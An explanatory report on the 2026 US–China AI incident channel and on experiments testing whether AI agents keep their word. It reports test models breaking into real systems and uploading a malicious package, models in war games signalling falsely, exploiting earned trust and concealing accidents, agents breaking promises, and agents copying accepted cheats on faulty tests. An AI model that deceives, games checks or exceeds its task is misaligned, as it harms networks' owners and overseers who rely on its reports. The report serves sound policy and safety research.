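In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a crisis channel for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of control. Government officials, not the AI systems themselves, would use the channel to warn the other side about something an AI system had done. Navies can film a near collision and satellites can detect a missile launch, but an official in Beijing has no comparable way to check an American claim that a program broke into a Chinese network on its own.

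### How the agreement came about

Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, had earlier published a proposal for an "AI incidents hotline" between the two countries. The governments themselves had done little. Their first AI dialogue, on 14 May 2024, produced no substantive agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. It was still their last full official dialogue on the subject in September 2026, as Xiao (2026), a security scholar at Tsinghua University, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

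Trump and Xi agreed to try again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman then announced an intergovernmental dialogue, but no incident channel or signed pact, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists on US–China technology ties were unsure how much the new consultations would achieve. Before the main talks in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister at a G20 gathering in North Carolina. Both countries also signed a set of principles on emerging technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

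At a meeting in Manhattan on 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese vice premier He Lifeng that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented the idea as a channel for communication rather than a treaty. US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The Chinese summary of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but included no response to the proposal.

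Leaving out chips limited the proposal to a subject where the two governments' interests are fairly close, since neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. It also meant that China would gain only the channel itself by agreeing. China's acceptance within a week therefore suggests that its leaders saw some value in the channel, although they may have accepted because it committed them to so little.

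Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI while his officials discussed them with China. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) wrote that a sweeping agreement was unlikely but that narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks was possible. On 25 September, the day the Washington summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced the dialogue and the channel, and the Chinese government confirmed both on 26 September.

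### Two versions of the text

Each government published its own wording. The American version is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese version is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares the two passages on AI, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

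| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text does not. Researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people, and few incidents so far would count under that definition. American officials clearly mean AI in general, so the difference is probably harmless. Neither text defines "incident", which could cause more trouble. Stan (2026) noted this omission in the White House text in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

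The dialogue and the channel are seventh on the Chinese list of eight outcomes. The same document says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If an American model broke into a Chinese defence network, either arrangement might apply. The Treasury led the talks on the channel and the armed forces are responsible for the memorandum, so officials could lose time deciding who should call.

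Kratsios wrote after the summit that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". A channel that only carries warnings stays within that limit. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but the analysts it cited thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### The November statements

Bessent described the plan again on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also confirmed they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

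Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. New American restrictions on AI chips had just caused fresh friction, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and said that AI should always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump publicly rejected global AI regulation that day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

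The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also reached an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first version is broader, because it would cover a drone picking its own target, which is hardly a major operation. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer approved each strike or only that someone switched the system on.

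Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but nothing about military decisions. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. For now, the understanding is best treated as one American official's description of a conversation.

The understanding could even make it harder for a government to explain an incident honestly. If a military model attacked a foreign network without orders, the government responsible would have to admit that no human had been involved, though it had reportedly promised that one would be. An incident involving a company's test model would be easier to explain, because the understanding covers only military decisions.

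Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new AI dialogue. But neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor AsiaOne's report of his interview mentions a session of the dialogue, and it is uncertain whether the exchange promised for November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the two governments have not explained

When the governments announced the channel, it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). As of 17 November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The September texts do not require either government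 to answer a message.

Like the AI channel, the Moscow–Washington hotline did not oblige either government to answer, but China has a record of leaving American calls on the defence link unanswered. Silence could be especially harmful on the AI channel, because an AI system that has got into one network may be moving into another while officials wait for a reply.

The threshold for an alert is also difficult to choose. If it is low, laboratories will have to report many small failures to a rival government, and they will resist. If it is high, the first real message may concern a disaster, and the officials who receive it will never have handled a real alert. Regular test messages and small reports would give them practice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is mainly concerned that neither government will have agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds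 and authorise a response. Without such agencies, it warns, the leaders' support would produce "a channel rather than a process".

### The test intrusions of 2026

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered real computer systems during tests in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes its cases in detail. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but the models had internet access because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

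In one of these incidents, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A package is a bundle of code that programmers download and build into their own software, so a harmful one can reach computers in any country within hours. This is the clearest example of an incident that might require a warning through the channel, because a Chinese company could have installed the package even if no one had targeted it. A useful warning would have included the package's name, the time of the upload, and instructions for removing it.

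Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had got into another company's systems during testing, according to CNN. The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. A break-in at one private firm would probably not count as a national security event under Bessent's proposal. But that can depend on the victim, and a model that mistakes real systems for a simulation may not distinguish a power station from a shop. Officials may therefore need to send a warning before they know whether the incident is serious enough to require one.

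### "It was our model, not us"

If one of these tests had reached a Chinese electricity company, its engineers would have found a skilled intruder working without pause from servers in the United States, and might have traced the servers to an AI company. They would still have needed to know whether a person or a model had given the commands, who had set the task, and whether that person meant to reach a real target. Most of the evidence would have been on American computers. A publication by CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for security studies, warns that where mistrust is deep, governments could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation.

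American officials could send the test logs, which record the testers' instructions and the model's commands. Chinese investigators could check the times against their own records and confirm that the logs covered the same intrusion, but they could not confirm that it was an accident. An intelligence agency could deliberately point a model at a real network and give it the same instructions, including the claim that everything was a simulation. The company would also want to delete passages that might expose unknown software flaws or secret testing methods, and each deletion would make the rest of the logs look less trustworthy.

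The American government would also be relying on what a private company told it, much as Johnson relied on Israeli assurances in 1967, and could pass on a false account in good faith. Since the accidents of 2026 showed that tests can run out of control, a government could also attack a network deliberately and more plausibly blame a runaway test.

A message can still be convincing if a deliberate attacker would be unlikely to send it. The table shows how two messages might change the minds of Chinese investigators who initially put the chance of an accident at 30 per cent and of a deliberate operation at 70 per cent. The percentages are invented for illustration.

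| Message from Washington | Chance of sending it after an accident | Chance of sending it after a deliberate operation | New estimate that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation, after China complains | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| A warning with instructions for removing the intruder, before China notices | 50% | 5% | 81% |

The estimate for the early warning comes from Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how likely it was to produce the message:

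(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.81

A late explanation of an intrusion is weak evidence that a government wasn't spying, because a guilty government would also give one. An early warning is much stronger evidence, since a spy who sent it would lose access to the network. It still isn't proof, because a government with several hidden intrusions might sacrifice one to look honest.

A trusted warning channel also has a drawback. Once Chinese officials expect early warnings, they will be more suspicious of the United States when an intrusion comes without one. With the numbers in the table, the missing warning lowers their estimate of the chance that the intrusion was an accident from 30 per cent to about 18, and a later explanation raises it only to about 25. Without a channel, the same explanation would have raised it to 39. That suspicion would be unfair to a laboratory that believed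 its test was sealed off from the internet, because it would have had no reason to look for victims and nothing to report.

As at Deir ez-Zor, the recipient of a warning can often act before checking it. Engineers can disconnect a machine or delete a package within minutes and inspect it afterwards. A rival could send a false warning to trick them into shutting down something important, so they would be wise to limit what they switch off in response. Even so, the channel will probably be more useful for warnings than for explanations.

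Public disclosure can make an explanation more believable, because a company's customers and regulators may catch it in a lie. Chinese officials may therefore find a company's embarrassing public account of its own failure more persuasive than a private assurance from Washington. But a careful account can take weeks, and the dangerous period may last only a day or two.

### Reasons to stay silent

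Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. This works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers and keeps the logs. Roytburg notes that China has promoted open-source AI abroad. Anyone can download an open model and run it elsewhere. If a Chinese open model caused an incident on a computer in a third country, its developer might learn of it only from the news, and American officials might take Beijing's silence for a cover-up.

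Both governments also have political reasons not to report incidents they do know about. In his CNBC interview, Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese official who reported a serious accident with a Chinese model would give Washington another argument for such controls. An American official would similarly worry about telling China how capable an unreleased model was. Keeping chips out of the September talks made the channel easier to agree on, but either side could still use a warning against the other later.

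The experts quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, but considered mistrust a main obstacle. A promise not to use incident reports to justify new restrictions might help, though neither government could easily bind its own legislators or courts to it.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum based partly on the two militaries' maritime safety talks. They argue that such contacts last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see a benefit. Technical staff could use the meetings to agree on what a log should contain and to review past incidents, as American and Soviet admirals did with film of their ships. The staff would then know what to ask for when a real warning came.

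The maritime talks are a mixed precedent. Beijing cancelled them over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, even though they were regular and narrow. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer contact on AI risks and, in the same conversation, again warned Trump about Taiwan. A new dispute over Taiwan could stop the AI meetings too, unless Chinese leaders decide that they need warnings about AI incidents as much as the Americans do.

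## Experiments on honesty and deception between AI agents

Officials do the talking on the US–China channel. On an AI-to-AI crisis channel, AI agents acting for different parties would exchange messages directly, with or without a person approving each one. A rival could rely on those messages only if the agents' words matched their actions, and if agents that had learned to bluff elsewhere did not also bluff on the channel. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on both conditions, though researchers ran most of them for other purposes.

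### Signals and actions in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, had three large language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, forecast its rival's next move, announced a signal and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score hidden from the models, with 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. He counted an action as matching the signal if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

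| Model | Action matched signal | Went further than signal | Held back from signal | Rivals rated its signals highly credible | Rivals rated its signals not credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% | 21% |

Claude's actions matched its signals much less often when the stakes were higher. For actions that scored below 200, which include conventional war and the first nuclear alerts, they matched 84 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 27 per cent between 200 and 500, and was 40 per cent above 500. In nearly all the mismatches above 200, Claude acted more aggressively than it had signalled. Payne thinks Claude was earning trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. A party with a good record on any channel could do the same.

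The scoring probably exaggerates the drop. Border skirmishes and all-out conventional war are only 40 points apart on Payne's scale, so a model could announce one, start the other and still score a match. A nuclear demonstration and a nuclear threat are neighbouring options but 100 points apart, so announcing one and doing the other counts as a mismatch. The simulation also included random accidents, which pushed some nuclear-level actions one to three steps higher. In Payne's main example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, the model signalled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose that campaign, but an accident escalated it to the all-out nuclear war that appears in the record. If the match rates include cases like this, some honest signals were counted as deceptions.

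The signals also arrived too late to warn or reassure anyone, because each model saw its rival's signal only on the next turn, after both had acted. The match rates therefore measure how consistent the models were more than how well they communicated.

Rivals learned to discount some signals. They could see the last five turns of signals and actions, along with any major betrayals from earlier, and they trusted Gemini much less than the other two models. But they did not notice that Claude's reliability depended on the stakes. They also drew too broad a lesson from GPT-5.2, which lost all four of its open-ended games against other models after repeatedly threatening more than it carried out. In games with a deadline, it followed through and won six out of eight. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs and lost to a nuclear strike. The models seem to have judged each rival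 by one overall reputation. Tracking a separate reputation for high-stakes messages would have served them better.

### Forty-six accidents and no explanations

Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Only the affected model learned that the escalation was unintended. The simulation prompted it to consider telling its rival, but no model ever did. One reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing. Rivals generally took the accidents for aggression and attributed them to the other side's character, much as Jervis found that human leaders do. By a rough count from Payne's figures, accidents may have caused about a third of the cases where a model acted well beyond what it had signaled, so a rival could plausibly have believed that such an action was an accident.

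The models had little reason to admit accidents in these games. Territory went to the side that took the more violent action, so a model gained by seeming ready to escalate, and one side's gain was the other's loss. The rival also had no way to check a claim of accident. In a real crisis, a government that fires a missile by mistake usually has more to fear from retaliation than it could gain from looking reckless. The models' failure to admit accidents is therefore weaker evidence about crises that both sides want to end.

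Messages did help agents recover from accidents in another experiment. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), language models played repeated games in which random noise sometimes changed a player's intended move. After both sides had defected, agents with a neutral persona returned to cooperation with a probability of 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. The messages gave information about an agent's next move, so its partner could treat an unexpected defection as noise. This is the nearest published result to one agent believing another's claim that a defection was an accident, though the agents were announcing their next moves rather than explaining what had gone wrong.

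### Promises in simpler games

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine models and then let each choose its action in private. The models broke the promises in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, mostly without mentioning it in their written reasoning. They had not chosen the promises, and each game lasted one round, so they had no reputation to protect.

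A second study by the same group, *When Agents Lie* (2026), had GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 play in groups of five over ten rounds and write their own announcements. The rate of broken promises ranged from zero to 98.6 per cent, depending on the game and the model. Claude broke no promises in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, so a false promise could easily hurt the liar too. In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90 per cent of the breaches already appeared in the agent's private plan.

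A crisis channel needs rivals who can tell each other the truth without cooperating, and two of the models learned to do this. In one game, five diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish and let the others help pay for it. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both at first announced the cheap dish about nine times in ten and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4 on a five-point scale, although neither had become more generous. But by then lying no longer fooled anyone, so they had nothing to lose by being honest.

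Llama did badly in the same game because it acted as though announcements were binding. When one Llama agent played with four Claude agents, it earned an average of 0.02 a round while they earned 2.62, and the gap persisted for all ten rounds. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) found a similar division after a betrayal, when some agents began defecting and others kept trying to cooperate and were exploited. One developer's agent could therefore treat a crisis message as a commitment while another developer's agent treats the same message as non-binding.

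In Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), pairs of agents chose each period whether to attack or do nothing. War broke out in 65 per cent of games without messages and 42.5 per cent of games with them. Nearly all the wars began in the first period, before either agent could read a message, so the prospect of talking, rather than any reassurance exchanged, seems to have made the agents more cautious. Messages did little for an agent facing a determined attacker. Wars in which both sides struck at once fell from 27 to 7, but one-sided attacks went from 25 to 27.

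Some agents proposed their own crisis rules. One GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND", similar to the advance notices governments send before missile tests. In a version without messages, Chupilkin told the agents that the game would end after exactly ten periods, and every game ended in war. This fits the earlier argument that a channel does less to keep parties honest when they expect it to end soon.

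Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found another effect that does not depend on honesty. In four small open models, non-binding messages cut the rate at which agents switched between actions from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent. Agents that switch less often are easier to predict, though they may be consistently hostile.

Agents rarely agreed to stop fighting in *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game between models. They accepted 3 of 46 ceasefire offers and 1 of 14 peace offers, and the accepted peace offer followed a threat of nuclear attack. These refusals are poor evidence that the agents disbelieved the offers, since a side that expects to win may refuse an offer it thinks is sincere. The 2024 wargames in which several models tended to escalate are also of limited use now, because *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025)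 reports that either a less random setting or a prompt to reflect cut violent escalation by more than 80 per cent.

An agent can also send a false message without meaning to deceive. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents that make promises they have no means of keeping. On a crisis channel, such an agent might promise to halt a program it does not control, and its rival would have trouble telling the mistake from a lie.

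A few researchers have tried adding checks to what agents tell each other. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) built verification into the agents' negotiation protocol and found only a modest gain. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) proposes that agents send reasoning that others can partly check, with random audits to discourage false explanations. Both papers apply these checks to ordinary dealings between agents and do not include a separate channel for emergencies.

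### Whether training in one kind of dishonesty spreads

A developer might want an agent that bluffs in bargaining, where the other side expects it, but always tells the truth in a crisis. Research on fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) suggests that this may be hard. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, so a model may answer some questions well and others badly. It also reports signs that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can help predict which answers will get worse.

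Anthropic found something similar in November 2025 with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ones, according to the summary of the study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute.

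How the training describes cheating affects whether the bad behaviour spreads. A blog post, *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), quotes Anthropic's account of limiting the spread to other behaviour by adding a single line to the training prompt that told the model the hack was acceptable. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the model had learned from its earlier training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission broke this link. Betley's group had also found that the spread disappeared when the training requests said the insecure code was for a security class.

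By analogy, telling a bargaining agent always to be honest and then rewarding it for bluffing would be risky, because the agent would be learning to break its rules and might break them in a crisis too. Openly permitting bluffing in bargaining might avoid this. But none of these studies trained a model to bluff. A bluff that everyone expects breaks no rule, so bluffing may be less likely than cheating to spread to other situations, whether or not the developer explicitly permits it.

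The remedy may also hide the problem. The blog's author objected that a fix that depends on the wording of a prompt doesn't solve the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that after common remedies, a model can pass ordinary tests but still misbehave when something in the situation triggers it. A crisis could easily resemble the bargaining that came before it, with the same rival and much the same subject, and the agent would have to recognise that bluffing was no longer allowed. Anthropic's test intrusions of 2026 give some reason to doubt that it would, since those models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

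### Cheating that passes between agents

Dishonesty can also spread without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. About four-fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. In most experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' work. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's behavior in several of these experiments, which also differed in other details.

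| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, when working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

In the first round of one experiment, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

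The cheating carried over to new problems, but only under some conditions. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Yet on the second problem in these networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The habit seems to have depended mostly on what was in the agent's context, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. It might therefore be safer to have a fresh agent write crisis messages than one that has been bluffing for hours.

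Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When the record carried no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. In another experiment, an honest agent's note in the shared record explaining why it had given up on the problem made almost no difference. A separate place for warnings may help, but that experiment also used an accepted cheat, which could explain the difference.

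These agents were teammates cheating on a test, not rivals lying to each other. On a crisis channel, one side's agents might see a colleague's false message succeed and copy it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a possible case of such copying outside the laboratory, in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. The strength of the effect is unclear, because the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

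### A test of a dedicated channel

No published study appears to have given rival AI agents a separate channel reserved for crises. Existing experiments also leave out much of what may keep governments honest. In Payne's games, a model could lose only a simulated war, and each pair of different models met only six times. The agents in *When Agents Lie* played for ten rounds and then started again without their memories, so they had no equivalent of the yearly naval reviews.

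A better test would pair agents from different developers in a long bargaining game where bluffing can help an agent but war badly hurts both sides. At random moments, an accident would turn a moderate move into an attack. Researchers would randomly assign each pair to have no messages, one channel for everything, or that channel plus a second one reserved for explaining attacks, with a record both sides could see. A referee would later reveal, with a known probability, whether each attack had been an accident. The researchers would count how often attackers said "accident" after real accidents and after deliberate attacks, and how often their rivals then refrained from retaliating. If the reserved channel worked, agents would make the claim much more often when it was true, and rivals would believe it even from an agent they had caught bluffing in the bargaining. The researchers could also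 test the honesty condition directly by varying the gain from a false claim and the chance of discovery. They would need about 90 accidents in each group, each from a separate game, to have a good chance of distinguishing a 50 per cent rate of truthful reports from a 70 per cent rate.

The same game could show whether bluffing spreads to other messages. Researchers could train some agents to bluff with explicit permission and others to bluff against their instructions, then compare what the two groups say after accidents. A few games should also offer a very large reward for one false reassurance near the end, after many truthful messages, to see whether agents would exploit their record of honesty.

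## How a crisis channel between AI agents could work and fail

Most ideas for keeping autonomous machines out of accidental fights borrow from human channels. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for drones and robot ships that meet a rival's forces. They modeled it partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and on prize law, the old European rules on which ships a captain could attack or seize in wartime. Captains needed such rules because their governments often couldn't reach them, and a drone running on its own software is in much the same position. But a captain can understand an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which Horowitz and Scharre thought no AI system of the time could do.

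Their agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near each other. Governments would share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries might open a hotline for handling incidents as they happen. Ideally the rules would be self-enforcing, meaning that whoever broke them would suffer for it. For example, an army that kills soldiers who surrender gives other enemy soldiers a reason to fight to the death. Prize law was not self-enforcing in the First World War. A submarine could obey it only by surfacing, which exposed it to attack, so navies abandoned it and sank ships without restriction.

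Rivals who can't read a drone's code can still watch what it does. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) lists features of an uncrewed vehicle that an observer could check, including position, speed, lights and radio broadcasts. An observer probably could not tell whether a person was steering it, how it would react to an attack, or sometimes even who owned it. The study recommends a signal for loss of control, which is close to a claim of accident and would be just as hard to check. It also warns that governments might drop such measures in a full crisis, because losing a drone is less serious than losing a crew and they may want to use drones for a limited show of force.

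Few people have worked on this. Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether the agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that one participant at a workshop that followed guessed that the people in the room had spent more hours on such measures that day than anyone had before.

Research on civilian agents offers some components for a crisis channel. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents, much as roads have traffic lights as well as trained drivers. These systems would tie an agent to a legally responsible person or company, certify some of its properties, let people intervene, and report incidents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A crisis channel is meant to reduce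 the first two, but it could make collusion easier.

Agents can already use several common protocols. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which lets them hand each other tasks. The core of the Model Context Protocol gives two agents no way to authenticate each other. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that no technical standard covers the whole process by which people delegate authority to agents, and that no jurisdiction has settled who is liable for what an autonomous agent does. Security research on these protocols is still fragmented, according to *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026). The protocols' designers mostly had in mind agents that want to do business together, not agents whose owners are close to a fight.

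There seem to be few proposals for a direct crisis channel between AI agents. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) comes close by calling for "AI-compatible communication protocols between nations" before anyone deploys autonomous weapons, though that phrase could cover links between officials as well as between agents. The design below therefore draws on human crisis channels and aviation, and nobody has tested it.

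### How two airliners agree to miss each other

Airliners already carry machines that exchange urgent messages and coordinate a response within seconds. This Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic controllers. Work on such a system began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and the United States required TCAS on larger airliners by the end of 1993.

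A TCAS unit repeatedly queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time left before the closest approach:

time left = distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, so when they are ten nautical miles apart they have 40 seconds before they meet. As that time runs down, the unit first warns the pilots of traffic and then tells them to climb or descend.

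The two units must not both choose "climb". The FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains in a 2011 booklet how they avoid this. If the unit on aircraft A detects a threat first and chooses "climb", it sends aircraft B a message that rules out climbing for B. B's unit has to check for such a message before it chooses, so it tells its pilots to descend. Both units repeat their messages every second until the danger has passed. If they both choose "climb" at the same moment, the unit whose transponder has the higher address switches to "descend", so they never have to negotiate.

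FAA safety studies found that TCAS would cause a few near collisions of its own but would cut the total by more than 90%. According to the booklet, earlier systems had worked in tests, but the FAA and the airlines expected so many needless alarms near busy airports that crews would stop believing them. Pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" sometimes moved the wrong way, so a later version of TCAS says "Level off, level off".

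A crew has good reason to believe a TCAS message, even though the sender gives up nothing by sending it. Nobody gains by announcing a climb and then descending into the other aircraft, so the rule is self-enforcing in the sense Horowitz and Scharre wanted. The design of TCAS assumes this shared interest. Rival agents need something more because one may benefit from the other's mistake.

### The collision at Überlingen

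On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 with 60 passengers were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working while a colleague rested, which their company had tolerated for years. The times in the table are from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators.

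| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, but both crews begin to descend |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb", and the pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
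| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order, then tells the crew that the other aircraft is on their right, when it is on their left |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew tell Zurich that they are descending on TCAS advice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The two TCAS units had coordinated a manoeuvre that would probably have worked. The controller did not know what it was and gave one crew the opposite order. The crew then had about half a minute to decide which to obey, and BFU found that the international and national rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller also confused left and right. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* suggests that this could have led the crew to believe in a third aircraft that TCAS was not showing,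 which would have made the correct TCAS message harder to trust.

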